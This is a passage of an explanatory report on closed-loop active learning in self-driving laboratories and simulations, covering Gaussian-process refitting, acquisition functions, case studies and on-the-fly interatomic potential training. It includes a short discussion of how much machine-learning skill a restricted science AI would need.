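# Closed-loop active learning in self-driving laboratories and simulation campaigns, and how much machine-learning skill it demands

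## What a closed discovery loop is, and why its use of machine learning matters

A closed discovery loop is a cycle in which software fits a model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next experiment or calculation, collects the result and fits the model again. When robots carry out the experiments, the system is a self-driving laboratory. King (2026), whose Robot Scientist project was an early forerunner of these systems, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a room full of laboratory robots becomes self-driving only when choosing experiments and reading results are part of the same closed cycle. Other loops use no robots and run entirely in computer simulations of atoms.

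### One turn of a dye-mixing loop

The easiest loop to follow mixes food colouring. In *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling with Browser-Based Remote Supervision and Closed-Loop Experimental Design*, Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026) set a pipetting robot to match a particular grass green. The robot made each mixture from ten units of liquid, using at most five units each of red dye, yellow dye, blue dye and water. A smartphone camera above the plate recorded the colour, and software calculated its distance from the target on a standard industrial scale where zero means identical.

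The robot began with six recipes chosen by a formula that spreads points evenly over the possible recipes. All six happened to contain red, and none came out near green; the closest was 43 units away.

In the first real turn, the software fitted a model to the six results. The model gave a prediction and an uncertainty for each recipe that the robot had not yet tried, and a scoring formula used the two to pick three recipes. The robot mixed them and the camera read them. Blue with water was 56 from the target, red with yellow was 69, and equal parts yellow and blue was 16.7. The software added these results to its data and fitted the model again, which completed the turn. The next batch of three included a mix of five parts yellow, two blue and three water that was 3.6 from the target. Two turns later the robot reached 1.6.

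It got no closer, and the campaign used up its 24 recipes without meeting the tolerance of 1.1 that Ayeche and colleagues had set. Campaigns for a blue and an orange also missed their tolerances. The problem seems to be mostly in the measurement. The recipe that scored 3.6 was the one the team had used to make the target, so the same liquids in the same proportions gave a different reading on a different occasion. Several team members work for the company that owns the optimization software, though they caution that a single run per colour cannot show that it beats any other method.

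### The parts of a loop

Every loop of this kind has the same parts, and the dye loop is a minimal example. The notation follows *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026).

- The *search space* is the set of things the loop may try. There are 286 ways to split ten units among four liquids, and 140 of them use more than five units of one liquid, which leaves 146 recipes.
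- The *objective* is the number that measures success, here the colour distance. If *f*(*x*) is the true result of recipe *x*, the aim is to find the *x* with the best *f*(*x*). Nobody has a formula for *f*. The robot only ever supplies measurements *y* = *f*(*x*) + noise.
- The *surrogate model* is a cheap fitted model that stands in for the experiment. For any untried *x* it gives an expected result μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which says how far off the expectation might be. The dye loop uses a Gaussian process, which computes both from the similarity between *x* and the recipes already measured.
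- The *acquisition function* is the formula that turns μ and σ into a score for each candidate. A recipe can score well because the model predicts a good result, or because the model is so unsure there that a good result remains possible.
- The *experiment* is the expensive step that gives the real answer. In a simulation its place goes to a *reference calculation*.
- *Refitting* means fitting the surrogate again with the new result included.
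- The *stopping rule* ends the cycle. In the green campaign that meant a distance of 1.1 or less, or 24 recipes, whichever came first.

Bayesian optimization combines a probabilistic surrogate with an acquisition function. In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) describe it as the most widely adopted way of choosing experiments in self-driving laboratories. Some loops use other methods, and some of these have no trained surrogate.

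People decide most of the list before the first experiment, and any mistakes they make carry over into the loop. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a second dye loop, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. They defined a match by how much light a mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. For one target, two different optimizers both found mixtures that met this definition, but the two mixtures were visibly different colours.

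The team could have looked for green by trying all 146 recipes on seven 24-well plates. Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, point out that the problem has an exact solution for anyone with good models of the dyes and the camera. They deliberately treat it as a black box because it is an inexpensive, harmless stand-in that still requires a laboratory to propose, make and measure samples. By contrast, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, stress how quickly real search spaces grow with the number of steps in a procedure. Four options at each of 32 steps already make about 10<sup>19</sup> sequences.

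The A-Lab in Berkeley runs the same cycle on these harder problems. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how robots there mix and bake powders through the night, an X-ray instrument examines the products, and each result informs the next experiment. When a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. People also set the direction of the work and check the results, which is important. The laboratory's best-known paper, a 2023 report of dozens of new materials, was later corrected after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

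### Why the loop refits

Each result changes which experiment is best to do next. If the software fitted its model only once, after the six red-tinted failures, the acquisition function would rank the remaining recipes in the same order for the rest of the campaign. The robot would follow a ranking made when there was the least data, and the good result for yellow and blue would not change it.

Refitting the model with that result raised its predictions for similar recipes and made them less uncertain. Five of the 18 model-chosen recipes came within five units of the target, and none of those five contained red. The software kept selecting some red mixtures until the end, with poor results. Presumably the model's predictions for red mixtures remained uncertain, but Ayeche and colleagues did not keep the acquisition scores, so the reason for any single choice is a guess.

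Ginsburg and colleagues tested how much frequent feedback helps. Their robot at Argonne National Laboratory mixed 128 samples in each of seven runs, with batch sizes from one sample to 64. Smaller batches, which gave more frequent feedback, generally produced closer matches to the target but took longer. This is the pattern one would expect, but the evidence is weak because each batch size was run only once, the random starting guesses affected the outcome, and the software proposed samples with a genetic algorithm rather than a fitted surrogate.

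Refitting also takes much less time than the experiment, so there is little reason to skip it. In the Livermore loop, the Bayesian optimizer needed about 16 seconds to produce each new mixture, while the robot and the plate reader needed about four and a half minutes to make and measure it.

### Finding the best point and mapping the whole space

The dye loop searches for one good recipe. A laboratory that wanted to predict the colour of *every* recipe would sample differently. Active learning in the broad sense covers both cases, because in each a model chooses which new data points are worth collecting. Many authors use the term only for the second case and contrast it with optimization.

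Mapping and optimizing loops work in nearly the same way. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the two methods twins, with the same surrogate and the same cycle of fitting, choosing, evaluating and refitting. They differ in the acquisition function. A mapping loop samples next where the model's variance is largest, however good or bad the predicted result. An optimizing loop weighs uncertainty against the chance of beating the best result so far, and as *Output-Weighted Optimal Sampling for Bayesian Experimental Design and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) notes, it does not aim to learn the function away from its best point.

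So a mapping loop for dyes would keep testing murky red-blue mixtures until it could predict their colors, even if the target were green. An optimizing loop would test them only while they might still include the best match. Its model may be excellent near green and useless elsewhere, which is fine for matching green but bad for anyone who later uses the model to match purple. This difference matters a good deal in simulation, where the fitted model is usually the product.

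### When the experiment is a calculation

*Materials Informatics* (2026) notes that new data in an active-learning loop can come from either a computation or a robot. The computations that matter most here concern the motion of atoms.

Molecular dynamics simulates that motion. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny step according to Newton's laws, and repeats. The steps have to be tiny because atoms vibrate so fast. A typical step covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps.

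Each step needs the forces, and the forces depend on the electrons, which obey quantum mechanics. An exact treatment of many electrons is feasible only for the smallest systems, so the usual approximation is density functional theory (DFT). DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space, instead of the joint behaviour of every electron, and derives the energy and the forces from that density. It is accurate enough to be widely used in computational chemistry and materials science, but it is slow. In its conventional form, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a calculation with twice the atoms takes about eight times as long. If one DFT calculation took a minute, a million steps would take almost two years.

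Researchers therefore use DFT results to fit an interatomic potential, a function that takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy and the forces on them. It runs in a small fraction of the time DFT takes and can come close to DFT accuracy for arrangements of atoms like those in its training data. It can be badly wrong for unfamiliar arrangements, and people often run simulations specifically to reach these, for instance in a melting crystal or at a surface where a reaction is under way.

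A loop deals with this by training the potential as the simulation runs. The simulation uses the fast potential until the model's uncertainty gets too high. The software then runs a DFT calculation on the current atomic arrangement, adds the result to the training data, refits the potential and continues the simulation. This loop has the same parts as the dye loop. The search space is the set of atomic arrangements, DFT replaces the robot and the camera, and the goal is closer to mapping than to optimization, because the forces have to be right wherever the simulation goes.

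### What a science AI would have to know

Some proposals for safer AI would build a system that is good at science but ignorant of machine learning, in the hope that it would be less able to improve itself or build other AI systems. Closed loops seem hard to reconcile with such proposals because they train models repeatedly. In the Livermore laboratory, the software updated its Gaussian processes for each of 36 mixtures in a campaign of about four hours.

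Fitting a Gaussian process to a few dozen dye mixtures is machine learning, though it is very far from training a large language model. A system with no knowledge of machine learning might be unable to run the loop, or might run it badly without noticing. In that case the restriction would deprive the AI of a major tool of modern chemistry and materials science, but the AI would lose little here if running the loop takes no such knowledge. Papers on self-driving laboratories rarely address this question directly, so an answer has to rest largely on inference from what they report about which people or systems did each part of the work.

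"Knowing machine learning" is too coarse a description of the skill a closed loop demands. This report separates three levels of skill: operating a learner (the part of the software that fits the model), supervising it, and designing it. It introduces this distinction as a working tool, not as an established classification in the field.

Operating a learner means running its fitting routine and using the output. In *NIMO Controller*, Yoshikawa and Tamura (2026) built a colour-matching loop in which the user assembles the experiment from blocks on a screen. One block selects the next mixture, and the user picks its method by name, such as random choice for the first few wells and a ready-made Bayesian optimizer for the rest. The user does not need to know how the optimizer fits its model. Twenty-one students from grades 7 to 12 tried the system in a 20-minute session at a science museum in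 Tokyo and rated its usability slightly above average, though some felt that they would need technical support and had a lot to learn first. The questionnaire did not test whether the students could run a campaign alone, but the results suggest that operating a learner takes little machine-learning skill.

Supervising a learner means judging whether its fit is good and correcting it if not. Qin and colleagues ran three campaigns with Bayesian optimization, which needed more mixtures than a language model they also tested. The third campaign got stuck, with a remaining error about five times that of the first. Its later wells were almost uniformly red, which the team took as a sign that the optimizer had settled into a narrow region. The loop still continued to its 48th mixture because it was meant to run without human intervention. A supervisor would have seen the red wells and asked whether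 the model's uncertainty estimates were too low, the assumed noise was wrong, or the plate reader had drifted. The remedy depends on the cause, since new random mixtures might help a search that has narrowed too early but wouldn't fix a faulty reader.

Designing a learner means choosing or inventing the model and the way to train it. For the same campaigns, Qin and colleagues wrote their own optimization code on top of an open-source library. They fitted three separate Gaussian processes, one for each wavelength, and dropped water as a variable because the other three volumes determine it. They also chose the acquisition function and set how much effort the software would spend searching for its maximum. But they kept the library's defaults for the noise model and the formula for similarity between mixtures, so part of the design came from the library's developers.

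A restricted science AI could presumably have the first of these skills without objection, and the third is the one the proposals are mainly meant to withhold. Supervision is harder to classify. Some of it is ordinary laboratory sense, such as noticing that every well has turned red. But telling an overconfident model from a faulty plate reader may require some knowledge of how models go wrong in training, which is close to the knowledge the proposals would remove.

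## How a self-driving laboratory refits its model and picks the next experiment

The dye-mixing software fitted a Gaussian process after each batch and scored the recipes the robot had not yet tried. Both steps use a few short formulas that can be worked out by hand when there are only two results.

### How similarity becomes a prediction

A Gaussian process assumes that experiments under similar conditions give similar results. The *kernel* is the function that puts a number on "similar". A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

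*k*(*x*, *x*′) = σ<sub>f</sub>² exp( −(*x* − *x*′)² / 2ℓ² )

The signal variance σ<sub>f</sub>² sets how widely the results may vary. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their results stop resembling each other. Suppose *x* is a furnace temperature and ℓ is 50 °C. The correlation is then 0.98 between two runs 10 °C apart and 0.01 between two runs 150 °C apart. A result at 800 °C therefore largely determines the prediction for 810 °C and barely affects the one for 950 °C.

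The model also needs a *prior mean* *m*, the value it predicts far from any data. Many teams rescale their results and set *m* to zero.

After *n* experiments, the software has a list of results **y**. It builds a table **K** of the similarities between every pair of measured points, and a column **k** of the similarities between a candidate *x* and each measured point. If the measurement noise has variance *s*² and **I** is the identity matrix, the prediction and its variance at *x* are

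μ(*x*) = *m* + **k**<sup>T</sup> (**K** + *s*²**I**)<sup>−1</sup> (**y** − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**<sup>T</sup> (**K** + *s*²**I**)<sup>−1</sup> **k**

These are the posterior mean and variance, which give the model's prediction and its uncertainty after accounting for the data. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of each result's difference from the prior mean. Results close to the candidate get more weight, and the inverse matrix stops two near-identical experiments from counting twice. Far from all the data, **k** is almost zero, so the prediction falls back to *m* and the variance to its prior value.

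The results **y** do not appear in the formula for the variance. As long as the kernel settings stay the same, the model's uncertainty σ depends only on where the experiments were, so results far from the predictions would give the same σ as results that matched them. The results can change σ only if the software also revises the settings.

Most recipes have more than one variable, so the model usually gives each variable its own length scale. It can then fit a yield that depends strongly on acidity but hardly at all on stirring speed. The variables also need similar numerical ranges. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give the example of a reaction with a pressure of 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> pascals and a mole fraction between 0.1 and 0.2. If the kernel measures distance on the raw numbers, pressure differences dominate, and the model treats mixtures of quite different composition as nearly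 the same experiment. They also describe the Matérn kernels, which allow rougher responses than the squared-exponential, as a common default.

### Refitting the kernel settings

People seldom know the right length scale in advance, so the software estimates it. It looks for the settings under which the results so far would have been most probable. That probability is the *marginal likelihood*. Writing **C** for **K** + *s*²**I**, its logarithm is

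log *p*(**y**) = −½ (**y** − *m*)<sup>T</sup> **C**<sup>−1</sup> (**y** − *m*) − ½ log |**C**| − (*n*/2) log 2π

The term containing **y** falls when the actual results are surprising under the settings. The term with the determinant |**C**| penalizes settings that would have allowed almost any results, so a very flexible kernel is not chosen just because it can fit everything. The last term is the same for all settings.

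A numerical search tries different values of the length scales, the signal variance and often the noise variance, and keeps the combination with the highest score. Training a standard Gaussian process consists only of this search, which with four variables has to find about six numbers.

### Scoring the candidates

The most common acquisition function is *expected improvement*. Let *y*<sub>best</sub> be the best result so far. An experiment that beats it by some amount counts for that amount, and one that falls short counts for zero. Averaging over everything the model considers possible at *x* gives

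EI(*x*) = (μ − *y*<sub>best</sub>) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *y*<sub>best</sub>) / σ

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under it to the left of *z*. The formula assumes that higher results are better, so the dye loop would use the negative of the colour distance. The next experiment is the *x* with the highest score.

Another popular rule, the upper confidence bound, scores each candidate by μ + κσ. A person usually chooses κ, which sets how much weight uncertainty gets in the score.

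### One round by hand

Suppose a process has one setting, *x*, between 0 and 1. Two noise-free experiments gave a scaled yield of 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so the best yield so far, *y*<sub>best</sub>, is 1. The prior mean is 0, the signal variance is 1, and yields above 1 are possible. The choice for the next experiment is between *x* = 0.75 and *x* = 0.9.

With a length scale of 0.5, the similarity between the two measured points is exp(−2) = 0.135. The candidate *x* = 0.75 has a similarity of 0.325 to the point at 0 and 0.882 to the point at 1. Solving the two equations gives weights of 0.209 on the result at 0 and 0.854 on the result at 1, so the prediction is 0.209 × 0 + 0.854 × 1 = 0.854. The variance is 1 − 0.068 − 0.754 = 0.178, so the standard deviation σ is 0.422. The prediction is 0.35 standard deviations below the best result, and the expected improvement is 0.159 − 0.053,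 or about 0.11.

The same steps give the other rows.

| Length scale | Candidate *x* | μ | σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The length scale alone changes the next experiment, even though the data are identical. With the long length scale, the software picks 0.75, because 0.9 is so close to the known result at 1 that testing it would gain little. With the short length scale, it picks 0.9, because 0.75 is now so far from any data that the model predicts its prior mean of zero there, while the good result at 1 still raises the prediction at 0.9 somewhat. If the software could pick any *x* from 0 to 1, it would pick about 0.70 with the long length scale and about 0.91 with the short one.

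Refitting can't yet determine which length scale is better, because the log marginal likelihood of the two results is almost the same with the long one (−2.3380) as with the short one (−2.3379). The choice then depends on the starting value or limit someone set in the software. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn more generally that small datasets can leave kernel settings poorly determined and the uncertainty too high or too low.

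If the experiment at 0.75 returned 0.85, the long length scale would become about 3.3 times as likely as the short one, while a result of 0 would favor the short one by about the same factor. So the loop can correct a bad initial setting, but the first few choices depend heavily on that setting.

The acquisition function also affects which experiment comes next. With a length scale of 0.5 and the upper confidence bound, the next experiment is at 0.75 when κ is 2 and at 0.9 when κ is 0.25.

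### What real campaigns add

Repeated experiments rarely agree exactly, as the dye loop showed. The noise term *s*² sets how much scatter the model allows for. Wakabayashi and Otsuka convert typical values to percentages for results scaled to unit variance: an *s*² of 0.001 to 0.01 means a scatter of roughly 3 to 10%, and 0.1 means about 32%. Setting *s*² to zero forces the curve through every measurement, including inaccurate ones. Noise also makes *y*<sub>best</sub> unreliable, because the best result so far may just be a lucky reading. A loop can check this if it is allowed to repeat earlier conditions.

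If a robot runs samples in batches of 24, the software has to choose all 24 before any results come back. The 24 highest-scoring candidates would tend to be near-copies of one experiment. One remedy is to choose the best candidate, update the model as if that experiment had returned exactly its predicted value, and choose again. Because the assumed result matches the prediction, the model's predictions don't change, but the uncertainty nearby shrinks, which pushes the next choice elsewhere. Another remedy is to draw several plausible response curves from the model and take the best point on each. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that an electrolyte campaign used a version of this to propose 48 compositions at a time. When experiments finish at different times, the software also has to track those still running, or it may order the same experiment twice.

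When an experiment has several goals, a weighted sum can combine them into one number, but someone has to set the weights before knowing what trade-offs exist. Alternatively, the loop can look for the *Pareto front*, the set of results where improving one goal means giving up some of another. The acquisition function scores each candidate by how far it is expected to push that front outward. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Ada, a laboratory that mapped the trade-off between the conductivity of palladium films and the temperature needed to process them, without weights set in advance. Ada's software used a separate Gaussian process for each goal. In *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots*, Jha, Mukhin and colleagues (2025) also used a loop with two goals, searching for crystals that emitted light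 both efficiently and in a narrow range of colour, at whatever wavelength the user wanted.

*Constraints.* Limits known beforehand, such as an unsafe temperature, shrink the search space. Other limits emerge only during the campaign, for instance that some recipes never form the wanted material. The software can fit a second model that estimates the probability of success at each point, and multiply the acquisition score by it. A cruder method gives every failed experiment the worst valid score so far. Wakabayashi's group used this method when growing films of the magnetic oxide SrRuO<sub>3</sub>, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka report record transport quality for strained films of this kind after 35 growth runs. This substitution is appropriate only for real synthesis failures, since the recipe may have been fine if, for example, the X-ray detector crashed.

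Some experimental choices, such as which solvent to use, are categories rather than numbers. The usual encoding gives each solvent its own yes-or-no variable, which puts every pair of solvents at the same distance. Methanol is then as far from ethanol as it is from water, although a chemist would consider the two alcohols more alike. Some models instead learn a position for each solvent from the results, so that solvents with similar effects end up close together, but this takes data, which is scarce early in a campaign.

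### PoLARIS: 120 experiments in 12 hours

North Carolina State University's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes a fast loop that the university announced in May 2026 alongside a paper in *Nature Communications*. The laboratory, PoLARIS, makes nanoplatelets, which are sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick that absorb and emit light. The nanoplatelets in this campaign are lead-free double perovskites containing up to six elements.

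The researchers chose the starting chemicals and set the goal of the brightest light emission. PoLARIS varied the amounts of the chemicals, the temperature and the reaction time. Each recipe became a tiny droplet flowing through a heated channel, and instruments analysed it automatically. The software used the result to adjust the recipe for the next experiments. In one 12-hour campaign, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments.

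NC State counts billions of possible recipes, so 120 droplets cover almost none of them. A search like this can succeed only if similar recipes behave alike, an assumption that the kernel encodes. The university documents the campaign's speed much better than its modelling. It reports that the campaign improved brightness and found the best material in its class, but it gives no brightness figures and does not name the surrogate model or the acquisition function.

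Milad Abolhasani, who led the work, also claims that PoLARIS maps how chemistry and temperature control performance and helps explain why the best recipe works. The team used additional flow experiments to infer how the ingredients react. A fitted surrogate alone would probably not explain much. In *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials*, Scragg (2026) argues that laboratories built for optimization fit a single relationship between the machine's settings and the final score, combining all the steps in between, including how the settings relate to the real temperature and how the material forms. Such a model works for its own machine but extrapolates poorly.

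### SAMPLE: four identical searches for a tougher enzyme

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) gives much more detail about the modelling in SAMPLE, a closed loop for protein engineering. It was used to find versions of a sugar-cutting enzyme that survive heat. The team designed 34 gene fragments that fit together in 1,352 ways, each giving a different protein. Robots assembled each chosen gene, produced the protein, heated samples to different temperatures and measured how much activity remained. The objective was the temperature at which ten minutes of heating permanently disables half the enzyme. One pass from design to data took about nine hours.

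Many of the combinations do not work as enzymes at all, and a dead enzyme has no heat tolerance to measure. An ordinary upper confidence bound copes badly with this. A failed protein adds nothing to the heat-tolerance model, so its untested relatives keep their high scores. Rapp and colleagues therefore fitted a second Gaussian process that estimates the probability *P*<sub>active</sub> that a sequence works, and changed the score to

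*P*<sub>active</sub>(*x*) × [μ(*x*) − μ<sub>min</sub> + *w*(*x*)]

where *w* is the model's 95% prediction interval and μ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest prediction for any sequence. Subtracting μ<sub>min</sub> keeps the score from going negative, since multiplying a negative score by a small probability would make a doubtful candidate look better.

The team tested the change on older data for a different enzyme family, with 331 inactive sequences and 187 active ones. The test used a kernel with no length scale, which compares two proteins by the positions at which they match. Over 10,000 simulated campaigns, the new score and a close variant needed 26 measurements on average to find heat-tolerant proteins. The standard upper confidence bound and random choice each needed three to four times as many, so the unmodified acquisition function was hardly better here than having no model. Fixing it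 took knowledge of the enzyme and some skill in designing the learner.

For the real campaign, Rapp and colleagues started four copies of the software from the same six natural enzymes. Each copy chose three sequences per round for 20 rounds, using the pretend-result method to fill each batch. All four found enzymes that were at least 12 °C more heat-tolerant than the starting six, after searching less than 2% of the possibilities. The gains were smaller in tests run by hand under different conditions, but all four designs were still more heat-tolerant than the best natural enzyme, two of them by nearly 10 °C.

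The four searches progressed very differently. One found heat-tolerant enzymes by round 7, another needed 17 rounds, and a third found no working enzyme until round 8. All four ran the same code, but the robots' measurements of the six starting enzymes differed slightly between searches. Each search therefore started with a slightly different model and made a different first choice, and the differences grew from there. In two cases the quality checks accepted a false reading for an inactive enzyme. The team left both errors in, and the affected searches recovered as more data arrived.

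The test was an easy one. Rapp and colleagues point out that some laboratories could screen all 1,352 sequences, and that researchers already understand heat tolerance fairly well. Although each cycle takes nine hours, the 20 rounds took just under six months, including a pause of two and a half months for delayed shipments.

### Who makes which modelling decision

SAMPLE's software chose every sequence without human help, but people came up with *P*<sub>active</sub> and decided to multiply by it. *Accelerated AI development for autonomous materials synthesis in flow*, a North Carolina State paper based on more than 1,000 quantum-dot syntheses, calls choices about how the selecting algorithm works "meta-decisions" and argues that they matter more as syntheses become more complex.

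Software can take over some choices that people would otherwise make during setup. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a loop for growing SrTiO<sub>3</sub> films in which the software drew a new prior mean at random in every round, somewhere between the worst and best results so far, to keep the search from settling too early. The loop reached high-quality films after 44 growth runs. People had still written the rule for drawing the number, as they do for almost every per-round decision in a standard loop. That is why running one takes little machine-learning skill once someone has set it up.

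People normally decide these things once, before the campaign:

- what to optimize, how to turn raw measurements into a number, and whether to weight several goals or map their trade-off
- which variables the loop may change, over what ranges, and which conditions to forbid outright
- how to represent and scale those variables, including categories such as solvents
- which kind of surrogate to use
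- the prior mean, or a rule for changing it
- the kernel family, whether each variable has its own length scale, and the starting values and limits for these settings
- the noise model, and whether to fix the noise level or let the software estimate it
- the criterion for refitting the settings, usually marginal likelihood, and the numerical search that maximizes it
- the acquisition function, any constant in it such as κ, and the method of searching for its maximum
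- how to treat failed experiments and unknown constraints
- which readings to reject as faulty
- how many initial experiments to run, how to choose them, and whether to add older data
- the batch size and the rule for filling a batch
- the budget and the stopping rule

The software decides these things in every round:

- whether the new reading passes the quality checks
- the current values of the length scales and the signal variance, and of the noise variance if it is not fixed
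- the prediction and uncertainty for each candidate
- which result, or which set of trade-offs, counts as the best so far
- the probability that each candidate will work, if the loop models failures
- which candidate has the highest acquisition score, and which others complete the batch
- whether the campaign has met its stopping rule

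## How a simulation trains its own interatomic potential while it runs

A self-driving laboratory has minutes or hours to choose its next experiment. A simulation that trains its own potential has to decide at every step, about once per femtosecond of simulated time, whether to use the forces from the fitted potential or pause for a DFT calculation.

Running DFT at every step would avoid the choice but is too slow. In *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019) simulated one nanosecond of an aluminium crystal with 31 atoms and one vacant site. Each DFT calculation took over a minute on average. Their self-training simulation took 68.8 hours, and they estimate that DFT alone would have taken more than 300 times as long, or over two years. The event of interest, an atom hopping into the vacant site,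 happened only every few hundred picoseconds (a picosecond is a thousand femtoseconds), so a much shorter run would probably have missed it.

The other option is to fit the potential before the simulation starts. Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, say this usually takes 2,000 to 12,000 DFT structures, selected with a lot of trial and error. People also have to guess which arrangements of atoms the simulation will reach. On-the-fly training largely removes the guessing by fitting the potential during the simulation that uses it.

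### One turn of the loop

Most fitted potentials treat the energy of a material as a sum of contributions from its atoms. Each atom's contribution depends only on its neighbours within a cutoff radius of a few ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The software describes each neighbourhood by a list of numbers, its *features*, which stay the same if the whole arrangement rotates. The software calculates the force on an atom from how the energy changes when that atom moves.

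A single DFT calculation on 64 atoms gives such a model 199 numbers to learn from: one energy, three force components per atom and six stress components. This is partly why a few dozen calculations can be enough.

At each step, the program uses a formula to score how unfamiliar the current arrangement of atoms is. If the score is below a threshold, the program moves the atoms using the predicted forces. Otherwise, it pauses to run DFT and refit the potential, then resumes.

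Implementations differ in how often they refit. FLARE, the software of Vandermause and colleagues, starts with a single DFT calculation on the initial structure and refits whenever it adds data. The version that Jinnouchi and colleagues built into VASP, a DFT program, usually refits only after five new DFT calculations, or sooner if the estimated error reaches twice the threshold. It also skips DFT for at least ten steps after each sample to avoid calculating nearly identical structures. If the potential seems unreliable at some step, the program moves the atoms with the DFT forces instead.

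Older schemes had no such score. They ran DFT at fixed intervals, for example every 30 steps, whether or not anything new had happened.

### Choosing from a pool instead

A program can also let the simulation finish and then pick arrangements of atoms from the record. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) calls this pool-based learning. *Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Inter-atomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential example, the Deep Potential Generator, or DP-GEN.

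Zhang and colleagues wanted one potential for aluminium, magnesium and their alloys. They prepared varied starting structures: several crystal types, squeezed or stretched by up to 4%, with atoms nudged out of place, the two metals mixed at random, or one half of the crystal shifted against the other. In each round, the software ran simulations with the current potential, ran DFT on arrangements with high uncertainty and retrained the potential. The temperature rose from 50 to 2,000 K over the rounds. The simulations passed through about 650 million arrangements, of which the software selected roughly 29,000 (0.0044%) for DFT.

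A pool lets the software compare candidates and drop near-duplicates before running reference calculations on any of them. It also suits neural networks, which are slow to train, because one round of training covers a whole batch. However, the simulation keeps running after the potential has become unreliable, so its later arrangements may be artefacts of wrong forces. On-the-fly training can stop the simulation at the first suspicious step. Some programs combine the two methods by checking during the run and selecting a batch afterwards.

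### Three formulas for deciding when to call DFT

DP-GEN measures uncertainty by committee. It trains several neural networks on the same data, each from different random starting values. All of them fit the training data about equally well, so they agree on similar arrangements. Far from the data, nothing holds their predictions together. If **f**<sub>*i*</sub> is the force that one network predicts on atom *i*, the score for an arrangement is

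ε = max<sub>*i*</sub> √⟨ |**f**<sub>*i*</sub> − ⟨**f**<sub>*i*</sub>⟩|² ⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over the networks. Suppose four networks predict forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å, the usual unit for forces on atoms) in the same direction. The spread is 0.07. If they predict 0.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.8, the average force is the same but the spread is 0.57. The formula takes the worst atom because an average over all atoms could hide a failure in one place. Committees work with any type of model, but Chepkasov and colleagues put the typical size at three to eight models, and each one adds to the training cost.

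FLARE needs only one model, a Gaussian process. The variance formula from the laboratory loops gives an uncertainty σ<sub>*i*α</sub> for the force on atom *i* in direction α (*x*, *y* or *z*). The kernel compares two neighbourhoods by the distances within their pairs and triples of atoms, matching each pair or triple only with one made of the same elements. FLARE calls DFT when any σ<sub>*i*α</sub> exceeds a chosen multiple, usually one or two, of the noise level σ<sub>n</sub>.

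DFT results have little random scatter, so the noise level here represents errors that more data could not remove, such as those from the influence of atoms beyond the cutoff. FLARE re-estimates it at every refit, so the threshold changes during the run. In one test, Vandermause and colleagues simulated solid aluminium for five picoseconds and then heated it far past melting. The software made a burst of DFT calls as the crystal melted, but fewer than 100 in the whole run. The estimated noise also rose sharply, because liquids are harder to model, so the threshold allowed more uncertainty in the liquid than in the solid.

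VASP gets its uncertainty from Bayesian linear regression. It writes each energy or force as a weighted sum φ**w**, where φ holds similarities to stored reference neighbourhoods and **w** holds the fitted weights. The variance of a prediction is

σ² = σ<sub>v</sub>² + φ**Σ**φ<sup>T</sup>, with **Σ**<sup>−1</sup> = **I**/σ<sub>w</sub>² + **Φ**<sup>T</sup>**Φ**/σ<sub>v</sub>²

**Φ** stacks the rows φ for all the training data, σ<sub>v</sub> is the noise level, and σ<sub>w</sub> limits the size of the weights. **Σ** describes how uncertain the weights are, and each new DFT result reduces the uncertainty of the weights it is relevant to.

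VASP also sets its own threshold, which starts at zero. After every refit, it records the largest estimated error on the next arrangement. The model has just been trained on an almost identical arrangement, so this error is about the lowest uncertainty it can currently reach. The threshold becomes the average of the last ten recorded errors if they are reasonably consistent.

### The extrapolation grade, worked by hand

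Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, proposed a third trigger for moment tensor potentials. These potentials compute the energy as a weighted sum of *m* features, which are polynomial-like functions of the neighbours' positions. The software keeps an *active set* of *m* training examples, and their features form the rows of a square matrix **A**. For a new arrangement with features **b**, it computes

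(*C*<sub>1</sub>, …, *C*<sub>*m*</sub>) = **b** **A**<sup>−1</sup>, and the grade γ = max<sub>*k*</sub> |*C*<sub>*k*</sub>|

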